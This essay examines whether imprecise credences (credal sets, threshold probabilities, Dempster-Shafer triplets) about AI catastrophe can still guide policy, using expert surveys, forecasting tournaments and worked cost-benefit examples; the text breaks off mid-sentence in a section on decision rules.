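# Whether imprecise credences about AI catastrophe still support decisions

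## Credences, credal sets and threshold probabilities

A policymaker considering a rule for advanced artificial intelligence has to take some view of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Some people give a number. Others decline to rely on one, and the essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* defends that position. A third group will say only that the chance lies within a range, which can be very wide, such as 0.1% to 90%. A range that wide includes so many of the existing opinions that it may seem useless for making decisions. Imprecise probability, a field shared by philosophers, statisticians and economists, provides tools for checking what a policymaker can still decide with it.

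### From one number to a set

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. For some claims, anyone can calculate the right credence. In *Imprecise Probabilities*, the philosopher Anna Mahtani gives the example of a well-shuffled pack of 52 cards. Six are red picture cards, so the credence that the top card is one of them should be 6/52, or 3/26. For other claims, such as that it will snow in London on a distant New Year's Day, there is no obvious calculation. Anyone who names a number anyway is giving a point estimate, a single number offered as the probability of an event.

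Bayesianism, the orthodox theory of rational belief, holds that a rational person has an exact credence in every claim she can entertain. Her credences form a probability function, which assigns 1 to claims that are certain to be true. If two claims can't both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. She then judges her options by expected value, which is the sum of the outcomes' values, each weighted by its probability. A ticket that pays $100 if the top card is a red picture card has an expected value of about $11.54.

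A credal set replaces the single function with a set of functions that together represent one person's beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) suggests picturing a committee whose members each have exact opinions. Whatever all the members agree on is true of the person. If every function makes snow on New Year's Day likelier than snow on Midsummer's Day, she is more confident of the former. If every function gives New Year's snow a probability of at most 0.4, her credence in it is at most 0.4. Mahtani points out that where the functions differ, some questions about her state of mind have no answer, including what her exact credence is.

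An event's lower and upper probabilities are the smallest and largest probabilities that the members of the credal set assign to it, and together they form its probability interval. The policymaker's lower probability of catastrophe is 0.1% and her upper probability is 90%. Her interval for no catastrophe therefore runs from 10% to 99.9%, since the function with the highest probability of catastrophe has the lowest probability of no catastrophe.

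An interval summarizes the set but omits some of its information. Suppose she also has a range for a catastrophe before 2040 and another for one before 2100. Every function in her set must make a catastrophe before 2100 at least as probable as one before 2040, because any catastrophe before 2040 is also one before 2100. The two ranges may still overlap almost entirely, so the intervals alone do not record this ordering. Many authors add a technical condition to the definition of a credal set. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), for example, defines it as closed and convex. Convexity means that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set, so the range for a single event has no gaps.

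John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that many probabilities have no numerical value and that some pairs cannot be ranked. The statistician I. J. Good later placed most subjective probabilities only within an interval, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* recounts. The philosopher Isaac Levi built a theory of rational belief on sets of probability functions in *On Indeterminate Probabilities* (1974) and later books. Peter Walley's 1991 treatise on statistical reasoning did the most to collect the mathematics and popularize the term "imprecise probability".

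### Evidence too thin for one number

The main reason to use credal sets is that evidence can be too thin to favour one number over its neighbours. In the standard illustration, a person knows that one coin is fair, perhaps after seeing about half of a hundred tosses come up heads, but knows nothing about the bias of a second coin. Her credence in heads should be 0.5 for the fair coin. If she must name a number for the second coin, it will presumably also be 0.5, since she has no more reason to expect heads than tails. Her credence is then the same for both coins, although she has a good deal of evidence about the first and none about the second. A credal set distinguishes the two cases because every function in it assigns 0.5 to heads for the fair coin, while the values for the second coin range from 0 to 1.

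Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, sets out a version in which the only evidence about the second coin is that its chance of heads lies between 0.05 and 0.95. She reports the philosopher James Joyce's argument that settling on 0.5 here is irrational, because it means acting as if one had grounds for ruling out the other chances. Mahtani describes a variation in which the coin comes from a bag where every coin biased towards heads has a partner with the opposite bias. On Joyce's own account, a credence of exactly 0.5 is then appropriate. The person still has no idea how her coin is biased, but her knowledge that the biases in the bag are symmetrical justifies 0.5.

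Bayesians reply that the coins differ in how firmly a person holds the 0.5. Someone who starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely, and then sees one toss land heads, should move from 0.5 to about 0.67. After a hundred tosses with fifty heads, one more head should move her only to about 0.505. So a single probability function does reflect the amount of evidence, through how much it changes when more arrives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants this, but answers that it cannot explain why a person might reasonably prefer to bet on the fair coin, since both bets have the same expected value however firmly she holds the number. *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions* (Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues, 2024) mentions the same complaint, calling it the paradox of ideal evidence, in which a large sample can leave a credence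 unchanged, as if there were no new evidence.

A single number suits a coin toss, because a coin has two sides and 0.5 is the obvious credence for each. The Encyclopedia borrows a harder case from the philosopher Adam Elga. A stranger pulls from a bag a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How confident should an onlooker be that the next object will be toothpaste? The onlooker has no symmetry to rely on, and any exact answer looks made up.

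*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses a die to separate randomness from ignorance. Suppose a person has seen only three of the die's faces, one with a star and two blank. Going by those faces, she might put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3. But the three hidden faces could have anywhere from zero to three stars, so the true chance could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 4/6. The roll is random, but she is also ignorant of what the hidden faces show. Lohn argues that ignorance dominates in AI risk because there are no past catastrophes to count and much depends on how societies will respond to systems that nobody has built yet. Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, called exact numbers in situations like this "unwarranted and arbitrary".

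Philosophers dispute how much the argument proves. Joyce thinks that thin evidence requires an imprecise credence, whereas other defenders only permit one. Schoenfield denies that a concern for accurate beliefs could ever require one, and Elga, in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, argues for single-number credences from how people act on their beliefs. The width of a person's interval is also an unreliable measure of how little she knows. If one trustworthy witness tells her that a coin favours heads and another tells her that it favours tails, she has more evidence than before but may well still have a wide interval.

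### What a credal set is not

A credal set contains candidate probabilities without weighting them by how likely each is. People often read a range such as 0.1% to 90% as a probability distribution over probabilities, which does include weights. A policymaker who has such weights has a point estimate, even if she hasn't calculated it, because the probability of the event is the weighted average of the candidate values. If she thinks every value between 0.1% and 90% is equally likely, her probability of catastrophe is 45.05%. If she gives 99% of the weight to the bottom value and 1% to the top, it is about 1%.

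A related reading treats the range as a set of guesses at one true credence that the person has but cannot fully identify. Levi called this the "black box" reading and spent much of his 1985 paper opposing it. In his own account, all the functions in the set are permissible to act on, and no hidden one is correct. He used an urn devised by Daniel Ellsberg to show that the two readings can judge the same choices differently. The urn holds thirty red balls and sixty that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Anyone maximising expected value with one probability function would make the first choice only if red were likelier than black, and the second only if black were likelier than red. If the person has one true credence, the pair of choices is therefore a mistake. On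 Levi's view it need not be, since different permissible functions support the two choices. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* describes another reading, common in statistics, on which the unknown quantity is a fact about the world, namely the true distribution that generates the data, and the set is wide enough to contain it.

A statistical confidence interval is also different from the policymaker's range of probabilities. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus uses the term when he argues that poor estimates are no excuse for neglecting biological catastrophe, remarking that any "confidence interval" for its probability would have to be broad. In statistics, a 95% confidence interval is calculated from a sample by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Fifty heads in a hundred tosses give an interval of roughly 40% to 60% for the coin's chance of heads, and five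 thousand heads in ten thousand tosses narrow it to about 49% to 51%. Nobody has a sample of AI catastrophes, and the policymaker's range has no success rate, so it would be wrong to say that she is 95% sure the answer lies inside it.

The spread of expert opinion is the easiest of these to mistake for a credal set, because published estimates of AI risk lie so far apart. Lohn cites two groups whose figures, 0.001 and 0.25, differ 250-fold. But spread is a fact about a group, and each expert in it may hold one exact number. A group with no evidence can also have no spread, as when ten people who know nothing about a coin all say 0.5. Levi did argue that sets of probabilities are the right way to represent a divided group, and that a single person can be divided in the same way. Using a set has some advantage over averaging. Suppose one expert gives each of two events a probability of 1/3,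 another gives each 2/3, and both regard the events as independent. Averaging their opinions gives each event 1/2 and the two together 5/18, but independence would require 1/4, so the average loses the independence on which both experts agreed. Still, a policymaker who takes the experts' numbers as the members of her own credal set has made a judgment about which experts to include.

### The threshold probability

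Having a range is no obstacle to comparing two policies if the comparison comes out the same throughout the range. Let p be the probability of catastrophe if nothing is done, and L the loss a catastrophe would bring. A rule costs c, whether or not the catastrophe would have come, and removes a fraction r of the risk, so that the probability falls to (1 − r)p. Without the rule the expected loss is pL. With it the expected loss is c + (1 − r)pL. The rule does better when

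c + (1 − r)pL < pL,

which simplifies to c < rpL, and so to

p > c/(rL).

The quantity on the right is the threshold probability, at which the two policies do equally well. Its units cancel, so costs and losses can be measured in dollars or in lives, provided both use the same unit.

Take a cheap rule with c = 0.1, r = 20% and L = 1,000. The threshold is 0.1/(0.2 × 1,000) = 0.0005, or 0.05%. At that probability, the expected loss is 0.5 with or without the rule. At 0.1%, the bottom of the policymaker's range, it is 1 without the rule and 0.9 with it. At 90%, it is 900 without the rule and 720.1 with it. Expected loss is linear in p, so checking the two ends of the range is enough to show that the rule is worth having under every probability function in her credal set. She can therefore adopt the rule even though she is very uncertain how good it is, with an expected saving anywhere from 0.1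 to 179.9.

Changing only the cost changes the verdict. A rule that costs 10 has a threshold of 5%, which falls inside her range. At 0.1% the expected loss is 1 without the rule and 10.8 with it; at 90% it is 900 without the rule and 730 with it. The members of her committee now disagree, so she needs one of several further decision rules to choose. At a cost of 190 the threshold is 95%, above her whole range, and every member votes against the rule.

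Whether a range of probabilities settles a decision depends on where it lies relative to the threshold, not on its width, which was the same in all three cases. Somebody who puts the probability between 4% and 6% has no settled answer about the rule that costs 10, while the policymaker, with her range of 0.1% to 90%, has a settled answer about the rule that costs 0.1. For the cheap rule, the upper end could drop from 90% to 2% without changing the answer. But moving the lower end from 0.1% to 0.01%, which widens the range by less than a tenth of a percentage point, would put the threshold inside it. The answer is also sensitive to the rule's cost and effect, since a rule that cost twice as much, or removed 10% of the risk instead of 20%, would have its threshold at exactly 0.1%. So a critic of the cheap rule who accepts its cost and effect has to argue that the probability of catastrophe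 could be below one in two thousand, and showing that it might well be 1% would not be enough.

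## Experts' estimates and the intervals drawn from them

Some well-informed people put the probability of an AI catastrophe below one in two thousand, and others put it hundreds of times higher. Researchers have collected such estimates for about a decade through surveys, expert panels and forecasting tournaments. The estimates are hard to compare because one may concern human extinction, another the deaths of a tenth of the world's population, and a third a permanent loss of human control. Some also have a deadline of 2030, while others have none.

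### Tournaments, surveys and panels

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting competitions. For several months participants had financial incentives to change each other's minds, but few changed their own. When asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the median AI expert gave 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The superforecasters' upper quartile was 1%, and their lower quartile was too close to zero to read off the published graph, according to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

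The organisers also found that the form of a question can matter more than who answers it. When members of the public gave percentages, their median estimate of the total risk of extinction by 2100 was 5%. When they gave odds instead, after seeing examples of very unlikely events, the median fell to about one in 30 million.

The Institute then selected two groups, one "concerned" about AI and one "skeptical", and had them work together to find out why they disagreed. These groups gave the estimates that differ 250-fold, 25% and 0.1%. They were estimating the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, a wider category than extinction, although Lohn sometimes describes the figures as estimates of extinction. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that neither side moved much. The participants looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that might bring them together,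 but one of the best they found was expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point. According to Lohn, the concerned group gave weight to the precedent of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones, and trusted theoretical arguments with several steps. The skeptics distrusted such arguments and thought that sweeping changes tend to come slowly. The groups' median estimates of severe harm to humanity from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% and 30%. Much of their disagreement about 2100 therefore seems to be about how fast change will come and which harms count.

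The largest body of answers comes from AI Impacts, a research group that polls people who publish at leading AI conferences. In its 2023 survey, each respondent who reached the extinction questions saw one of three wordings, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the results for each. Asked about AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no time limit, 1,321 researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Another 655 were asked the same question with a limit of 100 years, and their median was also 5%. A third group of 661 was asked only about extinction or disempowerment resulting from humans' inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, although losing control is only one of the ways AI might cause the outcome. Different people answered each version, so no respondent was inconsistent, but a policymaker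 who treats the medians as measurements would have to explain how one route to the outcome can be likelier than the outcome itself. In the peer-reviewed version, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

Newer studies mostly cover disasters short of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked the panel how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate answers for two scenarios. If AI progress up to 2030 is slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant, the median expert's probability is 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and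 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%.

In late 2025, researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts to rate risks in three anonymous rounds. They used the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner 2026) charts the experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 under business as usual, which range from 12.8% for false information to 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities. Many risk-management frameworks class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The Delphi figures are at least twelve times what LEAP's experts gave for 2030 even with rapid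 progress. Most of that difference must come from what "catastrophic" means in each survey, since hardly anyone can think that false information has a 12.8% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2030.

A 2026 survey asked people who work in national security to compare the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe with their own threshold for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% put the probability at or above their threshold. Such a question suits someone with an imprecise credence, because she can know which side of the threshold her whole range falls on without being able to name a number inside it.

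### The public statements of September 2026

Estimates like these reached a mass audience when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes Hubinger's statement that AI "could kill all humans" and his personal estimate of ">10% within the next decade". Common Dreams reported that Hubinger also said the risk from present models is low, so his estimate concerns systems that companies have yet to build. His estimate is high even compared with those of other worried experts. LEAP's median expert, assuming rapid progress, gave half as much probability to a smaller disaster by 2050.

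Other researchers also commented, though not always on the same event. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board, gave no number but saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. He added that most people could die if humans lost control permanently, but did not say how likely that was. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* also cites two older estimates, a 10% to 20% chance of extinction from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and a 25% chance from Anthropic's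 chief executive, Dario Amodei, that things go "really, really badly". Hinton had told CNN a month earlier that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess.

| Group or person | Outcome | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Concerned forecasters | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 25% |
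| Skeptical forecasters | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 0.1% |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| LEAP experts, slow progress | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 10% |
| Evan Hubinger | Extinction | Within a decade | Above 10% |

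### What could justify 0.1% and 90%

The policymaker's lower probability of 0.1% happens to match the skeptical forecasters' figure, but some experts' estimates fall outside her range at both ends. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the AI researcher Yann LeCun at under 0.01%, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky at over 95% and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. The exact figures at the extremes vary by source. Scribner has Yampolskiy at 99.99%, and Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, has him at 99%. All three figures mean near-certainty, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe is a hundred times larger at 99% than at 99.99%.

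She could widen the range to include everyone's estimate, but that would change the verdicts on the rules. At LeCun's 0.01%, the cheap rule, which costs 0.1, raises the expected loss from 0.1 to 0.18, so the members of her committee no longer agree that it is worth having. At Yampolskiy's 99.9%, the rule that costs 190 is worth having because it lowers the expected loss from 999 to 989.2. With both estimates included, she loses the settled answers about the two rules that her original bounds gave her by excluding these opinions.

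Even if she trims the extremes by a fixed percentage, the result depends on whose opinions she trims. The middle half of the tournament's AI experts gave estimates from 0.25% to 12%. That range favours the cheap rule, whose threshold is 0.05%, but leaves the rule that costs 10 undecided, because its threshold is 5%. The middle half of the superforecasters ranged from about zero to 1%, which leaves the cheap rule undecided and rules out the more expensive one. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, notes that the middle 90% of answers from researchers in the 2023 survey ran from 0% to 70%. Because that range starts at zero, it can't favour any rule that costs anything.

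Kauk's own study gives a reason not to read much into a narrow spread of estimates. He put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models from 33 developers, asking each for a probability, a 90% interval around it and a short explanation. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers' answers varied five times as widely, but this does not show that the models know more. Of the models' explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers plausibly echo what people have already written. Human experts also read one another's work, so agreement among them may partly have the same cause.

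A better defence of the bounds would start from reasons rather than a head count. Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue against these forecasts, quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point that anyone assessing a risk must allow for errors in the assessment, and that for small risks this allowance often dominates. Suppose someone has an argument that the risk is one in a million. If she gives a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and would put the risk at 10% if it were, her overall probability is about 0.1% (0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001). To reach LeCun's figure, she would have to put the chance of a flaw at only about 0.1%. The same reasoning limits high estimates. Someone who has an argument that catastrophe is certain, but allows a 10% chance that it is flawed and sees little risk if it is, cannot go much above 90%. The two bounds are therefore not equally cautious, because the policymaker allows a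 1% chance that the reassuring argument is flawed and a 10% chance that the alarming one is. She might have good grounds for treating them differently, but she would have to explain what they are.

A range can also come from declining to answer one part of the question. Someone who accepts the LEAP experts' medians for 2100 but won't say how fast AI will progress has an interval of 2% to 10%, provided that the estimate for middling progress falls between those figures. This interval is much narrower than 0.1% to 90%, and its source is clear. The panel did give probabilities for the speed of progress. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gave a 23% chance to rapid progress by 2030 and 28% to slow progress, though a commenter argues that this summary misreports the answers.

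The bounds need to be on the probability of catastrophe if nothing is done, which is what p stands for in the formula for the threshold. Most of the surveys ask for the overall probability, so a respondent who expects governments to step in will already have lowered her answer. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay uses an asteroid to illustrate the problem. If people are confident that they would deflect it, the overall chance of a strike is close to zero, but that is no reason to cancel the deflection. The baseline is harder to define for AI, because companies try to make their products controllable for commercial reasons, and nobody has said how much of that effort counts as doing nothing.

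### The case against using the forecasts

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that policymakers should set all these numbers aside. They argue that a legitimate government owes people a justification for restricting what they may do, so a forecaster whose number supports a restriction must be able to explain that number. They see three ways of doing that.

A forecaster can base a probability on similar past cases, as an insurer does with drivers of the same age in the same city. Narayanan and Kapoor find no past case similar enough to human extinction caused by AI. People have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these is evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a theory. Scientists do this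 for asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of observed small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and by calculating how big an impact would have to be to destroy the world's agriculture. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and government. Forecasters are left with personal judgment, which other people might still accept from someone with a good enough forecasting record.

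Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record could be good enough, and support this with a calculation about two forecasters, F and G. The two predict different sets of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability, and G does too, except that G never goes below 1%. F is better by construction, but they differ only on events with true probabilities under 1%, which make up one event in a hundred. Under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened, F's average advantage is about 0.0025 on those events, or 0.000025 over all events. Single scores have a variance of about 0.1, so the average of n scores has a standard deviation of √(0.1/n), and n must reach 160 million before this falls even to the size of F's advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor accordingly put the number of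 forecasts needed to detect the difference in the order of a hundred million, or about a trillion with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. They conclude that a habit of overestimating small risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

The totals are so large mainly because F and G predict different events, and chance differences between the two sets are much larger than the effect of the difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, their scores differ only on the rare events, and about 100,000 questions are enough to give F a 95% chance of finishing ahead under either score. Roughly a thousand of those questions would be about events with a true probability below 1%. A larger error can be detected with fewer forecasts. Suppose a forecaster says 1% for each of 300 unrelated events whose real chance is one in a million. Average scores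 would not reveal the mistake, but a direct check of the 1% forecasts would, because almost certainly none of the events will happen, and if 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance of that.

That weakens the calculation more than the conclusion. Nobody has 300 resolved forecasts about AI catastrophes, and a good record on elections or coups may not carry over to them. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a forecaster who has predicted elections accurately and then announces that aliens will land within a year. Some support for their point comes from the tournament's organisers, who have since found no meaningful relationship among the experts between accuracy on near-term questions and forecasts of long-term risk.

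Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published numbers are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. In parts of the AI safety community, they say, giving a high estimate has become a way to signal commitment. The logarithmic score also encourages overestimates, since a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong receives an infinite penalty, while one who overstates a rare risk is penalized very little. They acknowledge that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate, but set those aside because, they argue, the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict people's freedom.

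Narayanan and Kapoor say that governments should ignore surveys that merely average researchers' guesses. They also mention criticism of the AI Impacts survey for non-response bias, the chance that people who answer differ from those who don't. Katja Grace, who has led that survey four times, replies to its critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have made its method look less robust than it is. But even a sound method would show only what researchers believe, and Narayanan and Kapoor object that researchers have little basis for those beliefs.

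The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research gave rise to the term "superforecaster", is trying to make the forecasts partly testable. Harford describes how Tetlock has joined the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems forecast AI-caused disasters of graded sizes, from the loss of a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. The smaller disasters may provide data to check the forecasts against, though the largest will hopefully never happen. LEAP includes a similar question about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gives it a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%. Within a decade or so, the outcomes could show whose expectations were badly off, but applying those results to forecasts of extinction would still be an extrapolation.

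One reader of the essay objects that if the forecasts are worthless, nobody can be confident that the risk is small either. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader argues that these should also be checked against the possibility that the risk is large. The objection is fair, and it roughly describes the purpose of a credal set. But it doesn't justify the policymaker's particular range. Her lower probability of 0.1% is itself a claim about a small risk, and if forecasters cannot tell 1% from one in a million, she cannot support it with their forecasts. If she lowered that bound to one in a million, the cheap rule would save an expected 0.0002 there, at a cost of 0.1. Her case for the rule would then depend on an argument like Bostrom's, whose inputs Narayanan and Kapoor would also call guesses, since no model can estimate the chance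 that it is itself wrong.

### Evidence for, evidence against, and ignorance

Lohn shares much of the distrust of single probabilities, but he proposes asking experts for more numbers. He says policymakers should keep asking how likely a catastrophe is, and should also ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

The mathematics behind this is Dempster-Shafer theory, which the statistician Glenn Shafer set out in a 1976 book. Ordinary probability divides all of an expert's confidence between catastrophe and no catastrophe. Lohn adds a third category and represents an expert's opinion as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty of catastrophe, N is certainty of no catastrophe, I is ignorance, and the three sum to 1. Belief in catastrophe is C, the weight of evidence for it, and plausibility is 1 − N, which is everything except the evidence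 against it.

Lohn explains the difference with the example of a witness. Mrs. Peacock, who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard of murder, which justifies a belief of 0.8 in his guilt. The other 0.2 is the chance that her testimony is worthless. Worthless testimony would not clear him, so the 0.2 counts as ignorance, and his guilt has a plausibility of 1.

An analyst with two experts has to combine their triplets. In one of Lohn's examples, expert A is 15% certain of catastrophe and expert B is 20% certain, and each is certain of no catastrophe for the remainder. Their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.20, 0.80, 0]. The analyst multiplies each part of one by each part of the other:

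- both point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
- both point to no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
- they contradict each other: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

Dempster's rule discards the contradictory part and divides the rest by 1 − 0.29 = 0.71. This gives [0.042, 0.958, 0], so belief and plausibility are both 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the contradictory part as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], with a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. The rules differ most when experts completely disagree. If one is certain of catastrophe and the other is certain of safety, Yager's rule gives total ignorance, while Dempster's requires dividing by zero.

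Experts at 15% and 20% combine to 4.2% because both rules assume that the experts are independent. Each then brings separate evidence against a catastrophe, and the two bodies of evidence reinforce each other. If the experts have merely read the same articles, the analyst counts those articles twice. For that case, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which raises each expert's figure to a power, here one half, multiplies the results and then rescales them. This gives about 17% for these two experts. Most people who publish estimates of AI risk have read many of the same arguments, so pooling is probably the safer choice for their estimates.

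The analyst's reading of the experts matters even more. Suppose that when A and B said 15% and 20%, they meant only that they had some evidence for a catastrophe and none against it. The triplets are then [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.20, 0, 0.80]. These don't conflict, and both combination rules give a belief of 32% and a plausibility of 100%. From the same two expert estimates, a policymaker considering the rule that costs 10, with its threshold of 5%, could therefore reject it using 4.2%, endorse it using 17% or the range of 32% to 100%, or reach no verdict using Yager's range of 3% to 32%. Yager's range needs care, because Lohn warns that belief and plausibility are not always proper bounds on a probability when experts conflict.

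Lohn uses triplets to argue that the concerned and skeptical forecasters could be closer than they appear. The skeptics' 0.1% might come from [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's 25% from [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would then have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, even though their probabilities differ 250-fold. They would disagree about the evidence against catastrophe and about how much they don't know, so its plausibility would be about 50% for the skeptics and 99.9% for the concerned group. If the triplets are read as intervals, the groups would also be closer on policy. Both ranges begin at the cheap rule's threshold, so the rule is never worse than doing nothing for either group, and both contain the 5% threshold of the rule that costs 10. The skeptics would have a settled answer that the concerned group lacked only for a very expensive rule, like the one that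 costs 190.

Lohn presents this as a mathematical possibility. Nobody asked the forecasters for triplets, and he thinks it more likely that the groups also differed in their beliefs, given the arguments each found persuasive.

The example depends on Lohn's formula for turning a triplet into a probability, p = C/(C + N), which leaves ignorance out. For the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], it gives 0.001/0.004, or 25%. Lohn adds in a footnote that, in Bayesian terms, ignorance is effectively a uniform prior of 0.5. But splitting the ignorance equally between the two outcomes gives 0.001 + 0.498, or about 50%. The formula in effect splits it one to three, the ratio of the known evidence, as if what the expert doesn't know will resemble what she does. That can be reasonable for a die with some hidden faces, but it is a large assumption when the known part is 0.4% of the whole.

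The footnote and the formula can agree if the expert starts at 50% and treats C and N as the relative strength of the evidence on each side. Odds of one to three then bring her to 25%. On that reading, the amount of evidence makes no difference. [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both give 25%, although the triplet was supposed to distinguish those two states of mind. The formula does even worse when there is no evidence against. It gives an expert with the triplet [0.001, 0, 0.999], who knows almost nothing, a probability of 100%.

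This problem does not affect belief and plausibility themselves, since they need no conversion, but the figures behind them are as hard to obtain as probabilities. Lohn concedes that both approaches are attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and that experts have had more practice with probabilities. He had found no earlier use of belief and plausibility for AI risk. The policymaker's own range corresponds to the triplet [0.001, 0.1, 0.899], which assigns 0.001 to evidence for a catastrophe, 0.1 to evidence against one, and 0.899 to ignorance. Lohn's formula converts this to a probability of about 1%, which is too low to justify the rule that costs 10. Splitting the ignorance equally gives about 45%, nine times the rule's threshold.

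## Decision rules for credal sets

A policymaker who keeps her whole range of probabilities, instead of converting it to 1% or 45%, needs a decision rule whenever the best action depends on which probability in the range she uses. There are several such rules, so two people with identical beliefs can act differently because they use different ones.

### Five policies and one range

Suppose she has five options. None means doing nothing, and Light is the cheap rule from the earlier calculations. Medium, Strict and Clumsy cost more than Light and remove more of the risk. A catastrophe would cost 1,000, and p is again the probability of catastrophe if she does nothing. The numbers are invented.

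| Policy | Cost | Share of risk removed | Expected loss | At p = 0.1% | At p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 1,000p | 1 | 900 |
| Light | 0.1 | 20% | 0.1 + 800p | 0.9 | 720.1 |
| Medium | 40 | 40% | 40 + 600p | 40.6 | 580 |
| Strict | 50 | 60% | 50 + 400p | 50.4 | 410 |
| Clumsy | 60 | 50% | 60 + 500p | 60.5 | 510 |

A policy's expected loss is its cost plus 1,000p times the share of the risk that remains. Light and Strict have equal expected losses when 0.1 + 800p = 50 + 400p, which gives p = 0.12475, or about 12.5%. Within her range, Light has the lowest expected loss of the five policies below that point, and Strict has the lowest above it.

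Most of the literature describes choices between bets and assumes, as Troffaes (2007) does in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, that the choice doesn't affect which outcome occurs. A policy that reduces risk seems to break this assumption. The policymaker can restore it by treating each policy as a bet on whether a catastrophe would happen if she did nothing, since her choice can't affect that. Strict lowers her expected loss from 1,000 to 450 if the catastrophe would happen, and loses her 50 with no benefit if it wouldn't. With Clumsy, her expected losses are 560 and 60, so it is worse than Strict in both cases.

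### Rules that remove options

L(d, p) denotes the expected loss of option d at probability p. The published definitions use expected value, which is expected loss with the sign reversed, so an option's highest expected value corresponds to its lowest expected loss.

Interval dominance removes option d if some rival e satisfies

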